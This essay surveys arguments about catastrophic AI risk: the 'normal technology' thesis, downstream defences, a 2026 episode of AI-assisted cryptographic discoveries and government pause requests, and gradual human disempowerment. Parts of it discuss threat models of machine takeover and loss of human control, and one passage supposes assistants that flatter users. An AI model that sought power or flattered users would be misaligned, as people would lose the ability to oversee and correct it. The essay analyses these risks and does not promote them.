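*AI as Normal Technology* is best known for arguing that AI will change society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, and expect its main economic effects to take decades. Developers have to invent new methods and turn them into products. People and firms must then decide to adopt these products, and may have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

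Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Nielsen that superintelligence would quickly give people cheap power over nature. They agree with him that power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. But they think people can stop very capable systems from gaining much of it. They also expect the outside world to slow down discovery, since drug trials and experiments on society take time and people will accept only a limited number of them. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

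Economic evidence from 2026 supports the prediction of slow adoption. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepted their economic case because growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. He rejected their view of the risks, partly because new abilities can surprise even AI developers.

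Discovery has been much faster, since it has not had to wait for factories to reorganise. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that more proofs quickly followed. Soon afterwards, the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid change of encryption methods after advances in cryptography (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

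However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof is finished once a computer has checked it. Someone who designs a weapon still has to build it and find out whether it works. The proofs are good evidence that AI can speed up discovery where thinking is the main obstacle, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in fields that depend on slow experiments, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger.

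Even in those fields, slow adoption gives little protection against a small number of attackers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. But one per cent of several hundred million users is millions of people, and in Bostrom's calculation a handful of attackers may be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in 2026 that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption, and wrote that their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption could even favour attackers, because a new defence does not protect a hospital or a power company that has not yet adopted it.

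*AI is not normal technology* (2026) also objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. The 2025 guide admits that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens, but it also argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, where better design cannot remove them.

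### Stopping the attack instead of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of defence is a better reply to Nielsen. They agree with him that safeguards inside a model will not stop determined attackers, but their reason is that the model often lacks the facts needed to tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords, and the email may be the same in both cases. They conclude that the main defences should be downstream, where the attack takes place. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. For biological weapons, they recommend controls on dangerous materials and equipment, and checks on orders.

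This objection holds that dangerous knowledge alone does not give someone the power to destroy. Nielsen considers a version of it the best sceptical response to his scenario. Societies have mostly allowed inventions and dealt with the problems as they appeared. A few problems, such as climate change, have been hard to handle, but he thinks institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other innovations. He expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term, and so expects people who worry about existential risk to keep seeming wrong.

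He doubts that it will go on working, because institutions need time and a sudden advance may leave them none. A defence may also be much harder to build than the weapon it must stop. His example of an easy act that causes enormous damage is starting a fire. People have had thousands of years to learn how to prevent fires, yet one estimate put their total cost in 2014 at about 1.9 per cent of American GDP, with $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses. A danger 100 times as costly would cost nearly twice the country's GDP.

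Downstream defences suit dangers that people already understand. A company that sells DNA can check orders against known threats, but nobody can check for the ingredients of an invention that hasn't been imagined. *AI as Normal Technology* also excludes military AI from its analysis because so much of it is secret, which leaves out some of the developers Nielsen considers least likely to accept safeguards.

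Another objection is that AI also strengthens defenders, so a cheaper means of attack need not give attackers an advantage. Software security provides the best evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, yet they have been used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In October 2026, Mowshowitz observed in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, but he did not expect this to last.

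Software may be a poor guide to other dangers. A company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. Even for software, Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition. Attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American policy on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, has been underwhelming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in November 2026, calls resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risks. If they are right, their preferred remedy is possible but mostly not in place, and Nielsen's worry about speed still applies.

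A longer view of history is more encouraging, but Nielsen thinks it would be foolish to assume that government will again improve quickly enough to avert disaster. In his postscript, he imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that each individual would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would probably have predicted ruin, but people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a lot, but those institutions took thousands of years to develop.

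### Whether the risk depends on the builders

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objects to treating the risk as a fixed property of the technology and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts Nielsen's starting point that AI can do both great good and great harm, but disputes that safeguards are bound to fail. He argues that whether someone can use a system to build a weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of the system, he says, depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

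In the illustration above, this would mean that people can change the 0.1 per cent figure. If careful development and good laws cut it to 0.01 per cent, the risk from 1,000 discoveries would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent. Nielsen's argument does not rule out such a reduction.

Nielsen replies that one developer's choices do not bind the others. As with laboratories that might one day make mirror bacteria, the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will drop its safeguards. Amodei thinks a leading company can counter this by setting off a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices when job candidates and customers reward them. He also wants laws to slow the most advanced development. Reputation may well influence companies that compete for the same engineers, but it would have much less effect on a secret military programme or on someone who downloads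 a model and removes its safeguards.

Amodei also admits that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to push its rivals towards better practices, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. He has a commercial interest in believing that the benefit outweighs the drawback, although he says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety.

The two men's views are closer than their slogans. Nielsen also thinks that good government could make superintelligence safer, and he wants new ways of governing far more powerful systems. A danger can come from the power a technology provides and still depend on what people do about it. They disagree about whether careful companies are a large part of the answer or, as Nielsen believes, may be adding to the problem.

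### Whether alignment work reduces the risk

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Nielsen's suggestion that this could be dangerous seems odd, and some readers thought he was recommending uncontrolled machines. He accepts that alignment may be necessary, but objects to people treating it as the whole of safety. In the postscript, he compares it to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who trains only the arms will eventually swim worse.

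His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and the product's success helped start a race among companies to build superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not share Nielsen's fears, also write that alignment was instrumental in the commercial use of language models. It is much harder to show that the method raised the total risk, because companies might soon have found another way to make chatbots presentable, and the method also reduced some harms.

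The two sides need to estimate how much alignment work reduces the risk of a takeover by machines and how much it adds to the risk from ruinous inventions by speeding up AI. If, hypothetically, there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover and an independent 10 per cent chance that someone uses a ruinous invention, the total risk is 19 per cent. Alignment work that halves the first chance lowers the total unless it raises the second above 14.7 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. People who think takeover is the main danger will usually support the work, but those who think defences against ruinous inventions are far from ready may not.

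Nielsen also argues, independently of these figures, that companies will pay for alignment anyway because customers and governments want AI that behaves well, so one more alignment researcher makes little difference. He advises people to work on kinds of safety that the market neglects, such as better government, a slowdown, or defences outside the companies. He claims that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

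The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a difficulty for this advice. He argued that if a single superintelligence is going to gain control of the world, it could stop anyone else from using a ruinous invention, and everything would depend on its goals. Alignment would then be the main aim. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a means to safety, and that companies would still supply plenty of it. He thinks alignment work has probably brought such a takeover closer in time but made it less likely to happen at all, and he calls the issue very complicated.

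Nielsen's own advice has a related problem. People who work on defences and institutions will increasingly need AI, and their use of it is likely to strengthen the companies that worry him. He says he struggles with this in his daily work, and he has asked readers for a way round it.

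## The cryptographic discoveries of autumn 2026

Nielsen's argument depends on general-purpose AI finding dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge. In 2026 this happened in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps information secret. AI models helped researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in several cryptographic systems, including some that protect the internet. The US government reportedly asked the companies to pause the work. The findings were not an existential threat, but attackers could use them, and outside experts have assessed part of the work.

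### What public-key cryptography protects

With older kinds of encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. That is impractical for a shopper and an online shop that have never dealt with each other. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on a key over a connection that anyone can listen to. It also lets a manufacturer sign a software update so a phone can check who made it. Each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key private, and the system is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

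RSA, one of the two main systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product if they are large enough. The other system uses elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued replacements, which cryptographers call post-quantum. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

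Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Most of these depend on the same few public-key methods, so a practical attack on one method could work against banks, hospitals and power companies. An attacker could read their traffic, impersonate their servers, or distribute harmful software with a manufacturer's forged signature.

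Changing the encryption method later would not protect messages that someone had already recorded. In December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to replace its system, the old method has to stay secure for 25 years.

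### From July to December

In July, Anthropic researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected a system in use.

Anthropic's next results concerned the post-quantum replacements. The company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November, after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that one paper describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three increase confidence in a slower alternative.

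The findings that alarmed the government were different and remain unpublished. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told officials over the summer that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not say which cryptography was affected. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call for a faster switch to post-quantum methods.

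The next day the *New York Times* reported that weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause.

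Accounts of the pause conflict. Reuters reported on 6 December that all three companies had stopped such work at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had stopped. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic still published its lattice papers at the end of November, after its reported October pause.

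### What outside experts concluded

A panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry examined the lattice papers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of compromising ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack would take more than 2^1000 (about 10^301) quantum operations even against the smallest versions of these schemes. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

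The attack matters in theory because it means enlarging the standards in one particular way would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects better versions of the attack soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

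NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to switch to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the unpublished weaknesses do not affect the new standards either, because the standards rely on different mathematics, but the public cannot check this yet.

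British cybersecurity officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects cryptography in current use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in *The Register* that Tsai quotes. The American agencies ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat", but not a narrower one.

Outsiders quickly tried to work out what the discovery was. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the agency's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

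These views may be compatible, because cryptographers often call a system broken when an attack is faster than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. For example, The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's July work cut the estimated number of basic operations needed to attack one version of HAWK from 2^150 to 2^108. The new figure is about four trillion times smaller, but a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need ten million years to complete the attack.

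### How far people directed the models

Nobody involved has described a model built specially for code-breaking. The NSA and its partner agencies linked the danger to the newest models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. But the companies were looking for weaknesses on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to give defenders time to act. In July, Mythos Preview worked on HAWK for about 60 hours in a system of several cooperating agents, with a human researcher involved. The companies have not revealed how much experts helped with the unpublished findings.

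Some of the relevant knowledge came from more general research. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions separate attacks that rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in the general theory of computation about how long computers must take to solve certain logical puzzles. These attacks target structured lattices, the kind that the NIST standards use. The theoretical gain for attackers is slight, but a ban on code-breaking research would not have covered the refutation. This supports von Neumann's view that the sciences are too intertwined for a narrow ban to work.

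The models' mathematical ability also helped defenders. Three of the four lattice papers supported the security of some systems, and Anthropic reported finding no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. Such failures are useful because cryptographers come to trust a system when many capable people have tried and failed to break it. The review panel used AI models to improve Anthropic's attack and estimate its cost.

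### Whether to stop looking

The NSA is considering rules that would outlast a pause. They might require security clearances for sensitive work and limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They might also let the agency see findings first, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

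One reason for restrictions is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption itself. A company that keeps looking for weaknesses accumulates secrets that other governments would want.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing research in an essay for *Fortune* that week. She wanted careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, though both companies also have an interest in being free to continue their research. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar objections from industry and independent experts, who said that controls would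 harm national security.

Goldwasser's argument is most convincing for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. They already exist in the mathematics, so if responsible researchers stop looking, someone else may find them first. The government's December warning resulted from research that an earlier pause would have prevented. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft, since a thief does not have to make the discovery. A pause might also be useful even if rivals eventually caught up, provided organisations replaced their systems in the meantime.

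There may not be much time to switch to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many hospitals and power companies will probably take longer. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, other people could find the same weaknesses before those organisations have switched. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems out of service.

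Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest. The agency both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it may prefer to exploit a weakness rather than have everyone repair it. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers already distrust the NSA, and he would rather have NIST speak for the government.

The companies could restrict access because very few laboratories held the findings, and those laboratories were willing to cooperate with the government. Even so, on the day of the government's warning, Valsorda published his guess about which systems were weak. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, physicists similarly work out the secret from the government's attempts to protect it. However, Valsorda's guess didn't give anyone a method for attacking the systems.

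### How far this was from a black ball

Breaking a code exposes information and lets an attacker impersonate people, but it kills only indirectly, for instance if someone uses it to shut down a power grid. Widespread fraud and blackouts could be very expensive and could kill people, but they would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Unlike one of his black balls, breaking a code would not destroy civilization by default.

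Replacements also existed before the weaknesses were found. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", or code-breaking, because the world was already moving to new systems (quoted in Willison 2026). He made exceptions in case AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, or secure public-key encryption turned out to be impossible. If only public-key encryption failed, people could still encrypt messages with keys they had exchanged in advance, perhaps by courier, but online business would become slower and more expensive.

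The review panel encourages organisations to combine two systems with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. But if any advance that broke one also broke the other, the chance would be 5 per cent. A model with broad mathematical ability could be more dangerous than a tool for attacking one system, because it might find ways to break several at about the same time.

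A cryptographic discovery would resemble a black ball only if it defeated every usable form of cryptography before anyone had a replacement, and if the attack ran on ordinary computers and was simple enough for thousands of people to find or copy. The systems it exposed would also have to be capable of killing people on an enormous scale, which is the hardest condition for cryptography to meet. A new pathogen could meet that condition much more easily, so the lack of disaster in this case is weak evidence about what would follow a comparable discovery in biology.

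## Artificial intelligence and the gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if nobody attacks anyone and no machine seizes power. Companies, governments and individuals would each replace people with machines that did the job better or more cheaply, and people would gradually lose their influence over society. As with fossil fuels and climate change, the harm would come from ordinary use, whereas the cryptographic findings were dangerous because an attacker could use them.

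### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument in six steps. They first claim that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so a government or company that treats people too badly weakens itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

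If AI replaces human workers, people lose some of their influence as consumers and as workers, because they have less money to spend and less labour to withhold. Some institutions already reward results that are bad for people, as when a media company profits from keeping its users hooked, and AI may achieve those results more effectively than human staff do. All this could happen without anyone wanting the overall result, because a manager who keeps human employees on principle may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

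Most people get their share of what society produces through wages. If wages disappeared, companies would serve whoever still had money, and GDP could grow quickly while most people had little influence over what the economy made.

Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If machines produced most stories, arguments and companionship, harmful ideas could spread without that check.

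The state needs citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that loses their cooperation may fall. AI could supply the revenue, the police and the administration.

In the fifth step, losses in one domain make it harder to correct losses in another. Voters might try to tax the companies that replaced them, but those companies would be richer and could spend more on lobbying and shaping opinion. In the sixth step, people can no longer command resources or influence events.

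The links between domains could also help preserve human influence, since voters who still control the state can protect their incomes, and people with secure incomes can pay for the culture they like. The argument therefore depends on a persistent pressure that reduces human influence. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this pressure to competition, which puts any company or country that keeps humans in jobs machines can do better at a disadvantage.

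### A state that no longer taxes wages

A hypothetical country shows how the state's dependence on its citizens could change. At first it produces 1,000 units of income a year, of which workers get 600 and companies keep 400 as profit. Later, AI-run companies do most of the work, and total income doubles but wages fall to 100. The government taxes wages and profits at 30 per cent throughout.

| | Mostly human labour | Mostly AI |
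|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,900 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Revenue lost if half the workers stop work | 150 | 15 |

The last row assumes that output in the first economy falls by half when half the workers stop working, while AI-run companies operate as usual. A general strike that would once have cost the government half its revenue now costs it 2.5 per cent.

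The government also has less financial reason to help people become productive. Suppose a training programme costs 10 units a year and raises wages by 10 per cent. It would bring in 18 units of extra tax in the first economy but only 3 in the second, where it would lose money.

Yet the second government has twice as much revenue and could easily afford the programme, and could even pay every citizen an income. The calculation also leaves out an elected government's need for votes. The worry is that citizens would depend on the government's goodwill and on the voting system, and would have little economic power if either failed. The government, meanwhile, would depend heavily on the owners of a few companies, who might threaten to move abroad.

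### Evidence from oil-rich states

Some governments already live on income that requires little work from their citizens. Since the 1970s, scholars of the Middle East have called them rentier states. They argue that a government with oil money does not need to tax its people, so it has less reason to answer to them. Smith and Waldner quote the theory's slogan, "no representation without taxation", in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

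*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) found that, of 114 countries under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent, none with a high oil and gas income per person had successfully become democratic by 2006. It also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which concluded that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. But most studies suggest that oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, as the revenue example would require in most rich countries.

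Even the effect on autocracies is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with itself over time, from 1800 to 2006, so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. They found no evidence that resource wealth harmed democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only around the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the timing supports the revenue theory, because the harm began when the money started going to the state.

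Smith and Waldner think the resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers, and that oil helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross counts Mexico's oil wealth as modest for its population, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. He also accepts that scholars have not agreed on how oil produces its effects.

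The comparison with oil states could understate the danger from AI, because their rulers still need human soldiers, police and officials. It could also overstate the danger, because oil states earn much of their money from foreign buyers, whereas AI-run companies might need local customers, which would give the government a reason to keep citizens' incomes up. That reason would disappear if the companies traded mostly with one another.

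### When lost influence becomes an existential catastrophe

People could lose much of their influence without an existential catastrophe if they might later regain it, as citizens of a dictatorship may. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: surviving humans must have lost meaningful influence over civilization, and they must have no realistic way of ever regaining it. They might still be numerous and well off. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a worse outcome, in which machines outcompete people for resources until humans cannot meet their basic needs.

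A gradual loss of human influence counts as existential even if people remain prosperous, because the definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Someone who cares only about comfort might not mind this outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that this judgment depends on values, since people disagree about which kinds of influence matter.

The hardest part to establish is that the loss would be permanent. Groups without power have often gained some by striking, refusing to fight or rebelling. These methods work best when rulers need the people who use them, so AI could weaken them by making rulers less dependent on people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo suggests that officials will delegate to AI because humans are slow, and then lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Both mechanisms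 are plausible, but they only show that recovery would be difficult, and a loss that people can reverse with difficulty is much smaller than a permanent one.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger from superintelligence is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up over a long period and erode society's resilience until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

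A simple model shows how this could happen even if shocks never became more severe. Suppose a society can survive any shock up to size 10, and the chance that a year's worst shock exceeds a given size halves with each extra unit. The chance of collapse is then 1 in 1,024 a year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. If smaller harms gradually reduce the limit to 5, the chance rises to 1 in 32 a year, or about 27 per cent over a decade. People would probably blame the collapse on the final shock, although the same shock would have done much less harm earlier.

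Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2035, where several failures together cause a catastrophe that none of them would have caused alone. Fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed trust, automated trading has made markets unstable, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

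This scenario includes a deliberate attack, so it is a weaker example of harm through ordinary adoption than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kasirzadeh's world also becomes fragile and breaks down, while in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario institutions may function very well but stop serving people's interests. A stronger power grid would help against that breakdown but do almost nothing to keep institutions serving people.

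Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid global disruption from Covid-19. The pandemic shows how fast damage can spread, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, and she wants researchers to test it with computer simulations.

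Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a more modest version of the case in 2022, when they described AI as a risk factor. One of their pathways runs through recommendation systems, which choose what people see online. By promoting content that makes people angry, these systems may increase political division and distrust. Legislatures then struggle to agree on laws, and fewer people follow health advice, so AI can worsen the response to a pandemic it did not cause.

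They also describe shifts in power between companies and states. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news on its site during a dispute over a law that would have made platforms pay for news. One dispute that ended in a settlement is weak evidence of existential risk. But they add that if AI surveillance helped make a repressive regime permanent, this would itself be an existential catastrophe.

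### Whether people would keep control

The most detailed criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish but points out that humans own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. He also argues that people with money would still decide which cultural products succeed, and that the leaders of states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control.

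Davidson therefore expects a few owners, executives and officials to gain enormous power while most people lose it. He thinks all humans could lose power even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

For most people, losing power to a small elite might not be much better than losing it to machines, and either loss could be permanent. The difference matters more for deciding what to blame, because an elite that remained in charge could choose to share its power, so its decisions would be part of the cause.

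Legal ownership may also protect people less than Davidson suggests. Property has value only while a state enforces the owner's rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have no way to recover. Legal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But Parliament fought one king and drove out another, so this history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual loss of power to people who governed more efficiently.

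Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Such delegates would help, but companies and governments would have them too, and could afford better ones. A tenant with a cheap AI lawyer may be no better off against a landlord with an expensive one. A government's AI may also serve a ministry perfectly and still work against the citizens the ministry is meant to serve.

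In the strongest version of the argument that Davidson could construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete across rival blocs. Users prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they have done. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected.

### Earlier automation and the role of policy

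Machines have replaced human labour for more than two centuries, while people in many countries gained political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, especially work that required thought. AI might eventually do nearly all work, including the new jobs that automation creates. The historical record is therefore reassuring only as long as some valuable work still needs people. Some still did in 2026, judging by the American employment and wage figures that persuaded the journalist Derek Thompson.

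Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out resistance. In their accounts, he says, feedback loops only make the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, change their minds and fight over AI, perhaps well before it becomes powerful enough to replace them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must then decide to walk through.

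Resistance could preserve human influence, but Jedlička does not claim that it will. He thinks the conflict itself may be one of the most serious disruptions. His criticism weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment is the likely outcome more than the claim that it is possible.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with help from AI. This argument is persuasive if the early signs are clear and people still have the power to act on them. Climate change has also developed slowly, and governments have still not reduced global emissions.

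The revenue example can also look like a problem of bad policy. A constitution could give every citizen a fixed share of the tax on AI-run companies, which would leave the state much less free to neglect them. But someone has to keep enforcing that rule after citizens have lost most of their economic power. If a country could adopt such protections without falling far behind its rivals, it would make sense to blame policy for any disaster. Otherwise, the technology and the competition between states would deserve more of the blame. Nobody yet knows how far behind these protections would put a country.

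### Attempts at measurement

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking what proportion of major company decisions AI makes and what proportion of popular culture it produces. *Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the cultural measure into an index, a weighted average of four scores: how much of popular culture humans make, to what extent they choose what gets distributed, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's cultural output is.

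Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, which could make the index easy to manipulate. Suppose a country scores 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, its index is 0.5. If the government gives the last two scores 40 per cent of the weight each and the first two 10 per cent each, the index rises to 0.62 without any change in the culture.

The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with Claude's, or lead users to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for these risks on a four-point scale from none to severe.

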